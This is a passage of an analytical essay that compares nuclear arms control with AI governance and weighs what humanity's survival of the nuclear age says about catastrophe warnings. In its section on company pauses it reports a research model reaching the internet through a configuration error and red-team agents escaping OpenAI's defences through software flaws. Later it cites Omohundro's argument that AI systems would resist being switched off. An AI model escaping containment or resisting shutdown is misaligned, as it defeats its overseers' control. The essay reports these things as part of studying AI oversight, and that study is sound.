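Baruch's plan grew out of a report that Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department that spring. They thought inspectors could not reliably catch a state cheating if it mined its own uranium and ran its own plants, so they wanted a UN agency to own every uranium mine and every plant that could serve a weapons programme. The agency would supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which experts then wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. It would also spread its plants across many countries, so that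 no country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Baruch made the plan harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to prevent it. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the state of their research and the size of their uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

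Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. In the final vote that December, ten members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little harm in failure. Baruch concentrated on the veto, although it hardly mattered, since the other states could go to war against a violator whatever the Security Council decided. The deepest problem was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also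 have shown them where the uranium plants were, and so where to bomb. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, misses this when it calls the power that states give up in arms control largely symbolic.

In 1957, governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes as much weaker than the Baruch Plan. People who now propose an AI version of that agency are therefore copying the compromise rather than the original idea. Even that compromise looks distant for AI, since Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could restrain the technology. At the same summit, Xi Jinping asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The UN General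 Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a larger one in May 2027.

The two governments have agreed on more modest measures. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which to share. In mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

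AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, because an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking leaves the same record as one who considers each one. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a formal meeting of the dialogue.

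The incident channel resembles the 1963 hot line between Washington and Moscow more than it does Baruch's plan. It costs little, reveals few secrets, and might keep an accident from turning into a war, but it would not stop anyone from building a more dangerous system.

International control of AI could succeed even though Baruch's plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that today's great powers know more about one another and have more compatible economies than those of 1946. But private companies build AI, and it is already in use all over the world. AI also has not destroyed a city, whereas support for Baruch's kind of plan came largely from the shock of Hiroshima and the war, and even that support had faded in Washington by mid-1946.

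### Limits on testing and spread

Governments achieved more with the treaties of the 1960s, which required them to give up less. Much depended on verification, or checking that the other parties kept the agreement. By 1963 American scientists could detect nuclear tests in the air, under water or in space without entering the Soviet Union. They could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so American negotiators asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the rest without requiring inspections.

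The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened the public. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare each state's declared uranium and plutonium with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later nine countries have it.

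The treaty was only one reason nuclear weapons spread to few countries. Many countries relied on American or Soviet protection and had little need for a bomb, and both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in 1991 because they had previously checked mainly what it declared.

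An AI treaty could limit chips, the data centres that house them, or the training runs that produce new models.

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Debris, sound and tremors, from outside the country | Small underground explosions |
| Nuclear material | Measured stocks against declared stocks | Secret plants |
| AI chips | A register that follows each chip from factory to data centre | Smuggling or an undeclared factory |
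| Data centres | Satellite images, power supply and cooling | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Records of the training, parts of which inspectors could repeat | False records, or chips kept off the register |

A treaty might require permission for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A leading chip of 2023 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need about 96 days to reach that limit. With cooling, they would draw some 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But better training methods would weaken the limit by reducing the computing needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like that. If the computing needed halved every year, then after five years fewer than 1,000 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

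In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips automatically save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can compare them with the developer's account. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a state used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would expose it about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample would not include any chips missing from the register.

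The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release AI. That seems realistic inside one country, where a regulator can demand entry to a building. Between rival countries, inspection brings back the problem of 1946, because an inspector in a data centre could steal the model or learn how to sabotage it. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which limits the spread of AI as controls on uranium limit the spread of bombs. But it offers China nothing comparable to civilian nuclear technology in return, so China has good reason to evade the restrictions and make its own chips.

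### Deterrence

Deterrence needs no inspectors and very little trust. In the 1960s the American Defence Secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted forces that could survive a Soviet attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population. Missiles on submarines made the threat believable because nobody could destroy them all at once. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept retaliation nearly certain. Neither country ever attacked the other, perhaps because of deterrence and perhaps because of luck.

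In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. The three think this threat of sabotage already exists and want to make it more predictable, for example by having states agree which actions would count as an escalation and by building data centres far from cities.

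The name is misleading because in nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under this plan it would threaten to attack a rival to stop it from building something. The plan is more like the preventive strikes that some people wanted to launch against the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe list several American generals and Bertrand Russell among their supporters. Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

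According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States held back from striking the Soviet Union partly because the American public was tired of war, and because a strike would probably have started a general war in which Soviet troops overran Europe. American officials also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, and the Soviet test of 1949 surprised most planners. A rival who underestimated an AI project that badly would sabotage it too late, and one who overestimated it might bomb a harmless data centre. Nobody knows which training run would be decisive, so a rival would have no warning comparable to missiles appearing on radar.

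Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a country can be sure of retaliating, more bombs add little to its security. They see no comparable limit for AI, where a better system might always bring a further advantage. The temptation to race or sabotage would therefore never go away.

The proposal does have one practical merit, which is that the threat of attack might push governments towards the inspections they now refuse. A country that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to show its rivals that nothing dangerous is going on inside. But this would work only if governments feared sabotage more than they feared inspection, and Stalin's choice in 1946 suggests that they may not.

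### Restraint by the builders

Scientists who objected to the bomb rarely delayed it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work continued. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms, but it never reached him. Truman overruled the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, even though they had official positions and his attention.

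Appeals worked better when they matched what a government was already considering. In 1957 eighteen West German physicists announced that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Their government had promised its allies in 1954 not to make any, so the refusal made an existing policy harder to reverse. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists, which added to the pressure for the test ban.

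The clearest success was in biology, where leading researchers in 1974 asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Laboratories apparently complied until participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. The field was small, depended on public grants, and faced no military demand for its results.

AI researchers have no such protection from competition. In 2026 employees of AI companies wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title. An employee who objects can only resign or try to persuade others, whereas Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies he wants to slow down. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI, but neither promised to stop if other companies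 continued.

The companies did pause some of their work that year. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week halt to one kind of training for models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its reasons included the attack on Hugging Face and the hacking ability of its new model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new rules. If an automated monitor reports a likely serious violation and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. Monitoring an activity adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it uses. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

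OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and that they escaped through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these flaws and cut off internet access for training. But on 23 October METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more weaknesses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults in the defences it uses, though 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* reports that the outside researchers had not yet confirmed that every problem was fixed.

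These pauses produced real repairs, and OpenAI accepted the delays without any law requiring it to. But the pauses were short. At the fastest rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can manage doubles every 89 days, so 11 days is about an eighth of a doubling. OpenAI stopped so it could continue more safely, which is a much smaller concession than deciding not to build something.

A government can impose a halt more abruptly. In June, American officials ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

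On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common rules. They have an obvious interest in making rivals bear the same burden, but competitive disadvantage is also the usual argument for regulation, and it explains why companies that pause alone seldom do so for long.

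The proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do as an agent. Training by trial and error, which OpenAI had paused in August, can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. The other tests in the proposal would therefore matter more.

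The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises.

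Audits might still help, since an outsider may notice faults that the staff have missed. The accord allows for governments to turn its measures into law later, but the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord was still voluntary in December 2026. A federal task force announced on 4 October had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

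### Was von Neumann right about restraint?

Von Neumann predicted in 1955 that people would not accept a ban on developing a technology unless the disasters they feared had already happened. The history of the hydrogen bomb and the failure of the Baruch Plan support his prediction. Nobody persuaded either superpower to forgo a weapon that might decide a war. When the two countries did accept limits, they chose ones that let them keep and improve their arsenals.

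The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence against him. More than 180 states have promised not to develop nuclear weapons, and nearly all have kept that promise for decades. They did not have to lose faith in industrial civilisation first, and many run nuclear power stations. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. The ban on biological weapons also counts against him, though less strongly, because the Soviet Union violated it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is useful even though a few countries reject it, because it leaves fewer governments able to start a nuclear war.

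This is less comforting for AI, because most of the states that gave up the bomb had protectors or no enemy that justified the expense, whereas the United States and China each regard AI as a contest they could lose. A single careless developer may also be enough to cause a catastrophe, so an AI ban that most countries obeyed would protect people less than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The hardest question is whether the leaders in a race will stop, and the record up to December 2026 supports von Neumann, who doubted that they would.

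He seems to have set the condition for restraint too high. The test ban came after fishermen fell sick, fallout was found in milk and a crisis over Cuba frightened people, but none of these was the disaster people feared. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet it led OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable work. A scare can be enough to bring about limited restraint, but its effect may not last. Serious American support for international control of atomic energy ended within a year of Hiroshima, and as of December 2026, only five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

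## What seventy years of survival says about such warnings

A common reply to people who fear AI is that scientists predicted the end of the world in the 1950s and the world is still here. Avey (2023) writes that early in the nuclear age, many people feared nuclear war would soon follow unless the weapons were banned or put under international control. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear-armed states have very rarely fought each other, even with conventional weapons. Gavin (2020) adds in *How Dangerous?* that over the same period the weapons became far more destructive and eight more countries built them.

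### What each warning predicted

This record counts against some of the early warnings much more than others. Szilard said a government could build bombs that would kill everyone. Years of peace have no bearing on that claim because it is about what is possible, which Arnold could check by calculation. Russell and Einstein said that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Nobody has fought such a war, so survival does not test their claim either. The studies of fallout and smoke do test it, and they suggest that some people would survive.

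Survival clearly refutes only forecasts that gave a date, as Snow's and von Foerster's did. Snow's date passed in 1970 without the explosion he had called certain, and von Foerster's passed on 13 November 2026 with a little over 8 billion people alive. Platt gave a probability, which survival makes less believable but cannot refute, because humanity may have been lucky.

People who cite the failed prophets often conflate the claim that there would be a nuclear war with the claim that it would kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year and that one in a hundred such wars would end humanity. The yearly risk of extinction is then 1 in 10,000, and humanity had a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving from 1955 to 2026, so its survival is almost no evidence against a risk of that size. The absence of nuclear war is more informative,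 because war would have been more likely than extinction.

### Seventy-one years without a nuclear war

If the chance of nuclear war was the same every year from 1955 to 2026, and that chance is p, the chance of seeing none in 71 years is (1 − p)^71. The table gives the result for four values of p. Its last column shows how likely each value should now seem to somebody who began by finding all four equally likely. Each figure in that column is the starting belief of 25 per cent multiplied by the chance of no nuclear war in the same row, then divided by the sum of the four results so that the column adds up to 100 per cent.

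| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 71 years | Belief in 1955 | Belief in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 25% | 56% |
| 1% | 49% | 25% | 30% |
| 2% | 24% | 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 25% | 0.03% |

Seventy-one years of peace practically rule out a steady risk of 10 per cent a year, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between lower figures. Peace for that long was about four times as likely if the annual risk was 0.1 per cent as if it was 2 per cent. A pessimist who initially thought 2 per cent four times as likely as 0.1 per cent should therefore now think them about equally likely. The usual statistical standard rejects a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, the record excludes only steady risks above about 4 per cent a year. Rejecting a risk of 1 per cent would take almost 300 years of peace.

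The person in the table should be more optimistic than in 1955, because their average estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war has fallen from 3.3 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. They should still be concerned, because their estimates leave roughly a 30 per cent chance of a nuclear war in the next 71 years.

The risk surely changed over time. American government estimates from the Cold War put it at 10 per cent a year at the beginning, between 0.5 and 2 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1 per cent in the 1980s. A risk of 2 per cent a year until 1980 and 0.1 per cent afterwards would have given a 58 per cent chance of peace throughout. Seventy years of survival is therefore consistent with a world that was quite dangerous when the warnings were written and became safer later.

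In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) explain that counting past nuclear wars can't tell us the risk, because there has been only one, in 1945, when a single country had the bomb and so nobody could retaliate in kind. They recommend breaking the path to war into steps, as Martin Hellman did in his 2008 study of deterrence. In his model, something happens that could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, the crisis develops, somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting grows into a full-scale war.

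Hellman estimated from history that the first step happens about 0.06 times a year and that a third of such events become crises. No history exists for the last two steps, so he tried values between 10 and 50 per cent for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The chance of 71 peaceful years is 99 per cent if the lower figure is right and 70 per cent if the higher one is, so we cannot tell from the peace which is closer to the truth. Hellman's historical estimates are also uncertain because they are based on only three events.

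Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used historical evidence and the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war at about 1.1 per cent, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent. Had those rates applied since 1955, the chance of avoiding any nuclear war would have been 46 per cent, and the chance of avoiding one between the United States and Russia 76 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since then is consistent with these estimates but does little to confirm them, because they were partly based on that record.

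### Near misses

The long absence of nuclear war is less reassuring if one nearly happened. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. But Baum and colleagues point out that in other accounts Arkhipov only calmed Savitsky down, and the submarine never came close to firing.

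The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and averted a panicked retaliation by not informing his superiors. It is probably wrong both that he kept the alarm from them and that this prevented a retaliation. Petrov called his superiors to tell them that the alarm was false, and the computer had also passed it up the chain of command automatically. At least three more levels of command would have assessed it. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so a satellite warning alone would at most have put the forces in a position to retaliate.

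How much Petrov mattered depends on how reliable those other safeguards were. If each of the three levels above him had a 10 per cent chance of believing a false alarm, and they judged independently, the chance that all three would believe it was one in a thousand. The real chance was probably higher, because officers who share faulty data and fears tend to make the same mistake, but nobody knows how much higher.

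Historians have also revised the story of Able Archer, a NATO exercise that November which Soviet leaders supposedly mistook for preparations for an attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) challenges that account with new evidence from the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries.

The wider dispute is over whether the world survived by luck. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes from declassified documents and interviews that it has been lucky, and that individuals several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that such confidence is dangerous, because leaders who believe they can control a nuclear crisis are more likely to risk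 one.

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. If each had carried an independent 5 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all 60 would have been only about 5 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 55 per cent. Most of the incidents were therefore probably not very close to war, though a few may have been, which would be enough to support Chatham House's argument.

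The known incidents are also not a fair sample. Bennett expects secrecy to keep any list biased and incomplete, but thinks a better one could help set a lower limit on the risk. A longer list would help only if historians could agree on how close each incident came to disaster, and so far they cannot.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People who act on a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. Suppose the scientists' warnings halved the yearly chance of war, from 2 per cent to 1. That would have raised the chance of peace until 2026 from 24 to 49 per cent, and the scientists would deserve thanks. But we have only one history to observe, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings helped keep the peace or were never needed.

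Fear probably did restrain governments. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that nuclear war is highly unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible and because leaders have come to regard the use of nuclear weapons as off limits. But a leader who expects to lose his capital has enough reason to avoid war without believing that humanity would die out, and Hiroshima had already shown what one bomb does to a city. Most of the credit for deterrence therefore belongs to the weapons themselves and to the mildest warnings about them.

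The warnings about worldwide fallout contributed more clearly to the test ban of 1963. The hot line set up the same year might have helped in a crisis, though Chatham House thinks it creates an illusion that the two sides could communicate when it mattered.

It is easier to show that a warning worked when the danger can be measured. In 1974 chemists warned that gases in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and instruments have since recorded less of these gases in the air. Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war like this. Without such evidence, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning prevented the disaster. That claim deserves belief only where one can trace a particular decision to the warning and show that the decision reduced the danger. Warnings can also backfire, as when Szilard's alarm about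 a German bomb helped start the American bomb project.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers think survival is misleading for a deeper reason. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so every species that looks back over its history finds that it has survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias, called an observation selection effect, makes people underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have wiped them out.

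Their main example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and would leave humans only a 10 per cent chance of survival. Among 1,000 planets like the Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then be alive on 550 planets, but only 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have the eruption in their records. The true chance is 5.5 times the frequency the survivors find.

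Let P be the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that people survive it. Of the histories in which people are still alive, the share that include the catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). P is larger than that share by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

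Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In the example, the chance of an eruption is known and is used to calculate what survivors would see, but real survivors have to estimate that chance from what they see. They should therefore also consider how likely they were to survive at all. Long survival is more likely if eruptions are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare.

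These numbers are not his, but they illustrate his point. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods, found one eruption in their records, and want to know whether the true chance per period is one in two or one in eleven. Each eruption is 90 per cent likely to be fatal, as before. Among people who survive that long, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as common if the true chance is one in two, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving that long is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. Together, these favour one in eleven, the frequency in the records, by about 72 to 1.

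Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, while we could not, but she knows the same facts about eruptions as we do, so he sees no reason for her estimate to differ from ours. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar argument about a planet whose sky stays blue only if no disaster occurs. If its inhabitants correct for the bias this creates in their records, they must also count the blue sky as evidence that the risk is low.

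The disagreement is about what kind of sample humanity is. Thomas compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from their long lives, because he would have found such people even if the diet were bad. If he had picked the ten as children and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the centenarians. Thomas's view that we are more like the children seems better, since nobody picked humanity out for having survived.

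The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war. If a war had a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 90 per cent chance of leaving people able to study the past, the correction would be a factor of only 1.06. Ćirković and colleagues mainly discuss natural disasters, and they say we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers that people create.

### How past forecasts fared

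The record of forecasters in general offers another way to judge the people who gave these warnings. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and judged just under half of the forecasts correct overall, and about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. The list is a good sample because Kahn and Wiener fixed it in advance, so nobody could select only the hits or the misses later. Deciding whether a vaguely worded innovation has arrived still takes judgment, though.

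Forecasts of AI have done worse on timing. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises that work and reports no sign that the dates were converging, and no visible difference between experts' predictions and other people's.

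They then examined five famous cases. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, were the best authorities of their day, but they were badly wrong about how fast they would make progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who said the field's methods would run into trouble, was right about a good deal. Volunteers who scored Ray Kurzweil's predictions found them surprisingly accurate, but much less accurate than his own scoring suggested. This is a reason to be cautious when forecasters grade themselves, as the AI Futures Project did.

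The other two cases were philosophical arguments. One was Steve Omohundro's claim that AI systems would generally resist being switched off. Armstrong and colleagues judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Because the five cases were chosen for their fame, they cannot show how often AI predictions come true, but they show that a forecaster's standing is a poor guide to accuracy.

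All of this work scores forecasts of what technology would be able to do. A study that scored a fair sample of warnings about catastrophe would be more useful here, but none seems to exist. It would be hard to do, because few warnings give a date and researchers would have to decide how to score a danger that people acted to prevent.

### What carries over to AI

Using failed warnings to judge the present one requires treating them all as members of one class. Forecasters call this taking the outside view. Armstrong and colleagues note that it improves accuracy in some fields, but that people who use it rarely justify how they group cases.

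The choice of which past warnings to count can determine the estimated risk from AI. Under a simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has failed to happen in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. Wiener's and Good's warnings cannot count as failures, since they concern machines more capable than any yet built. The warnings about hydrogen bombs, germ weapons, population and technology in general make four failures, and the rule gives AI a 17 per cent chance of ending humanity. Adding a thousand failed religious prophecies lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent, although they provide no new information about AI.

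The pattern of failed warnings is also fragile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a supposed trend by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in a large nuclear war, the survivors would not say that scientists always exaggerate. That war might have happened if an argument aboard one submarine had ended differently, so the pattern is a weak basis for predicting anything about a different technology.

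The survival calculation does not apply to AI either. It works for nuclear war because the arsenals have existed for decades and governments have had many opportunities to use them. No AI system has yet surpassed people at most of the work that matters, so humanity has not yet faced the main danger in the present argument. Even if we counted the past three years, a risk of 10 per cent a year would have left a 73 per cent chance of surviving them. Surviving them would also be weak evidence about later years, because the risk should rise with the systems' abilities. Our survival so far is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low, though this does not show that the risk is high.

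AI forecasts that name a period will be easier to judge. Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70 per cent within three years, for example, assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone may now find his estimate and a sceptic's 1 per cent equally believable. If humanity survives the three years under those conditions, that person should give Williams's estimate only a 23 per cent chance of being the better one. If governments regulate AI or companies agree to slow down before then, nobody will be able to score his forecast.
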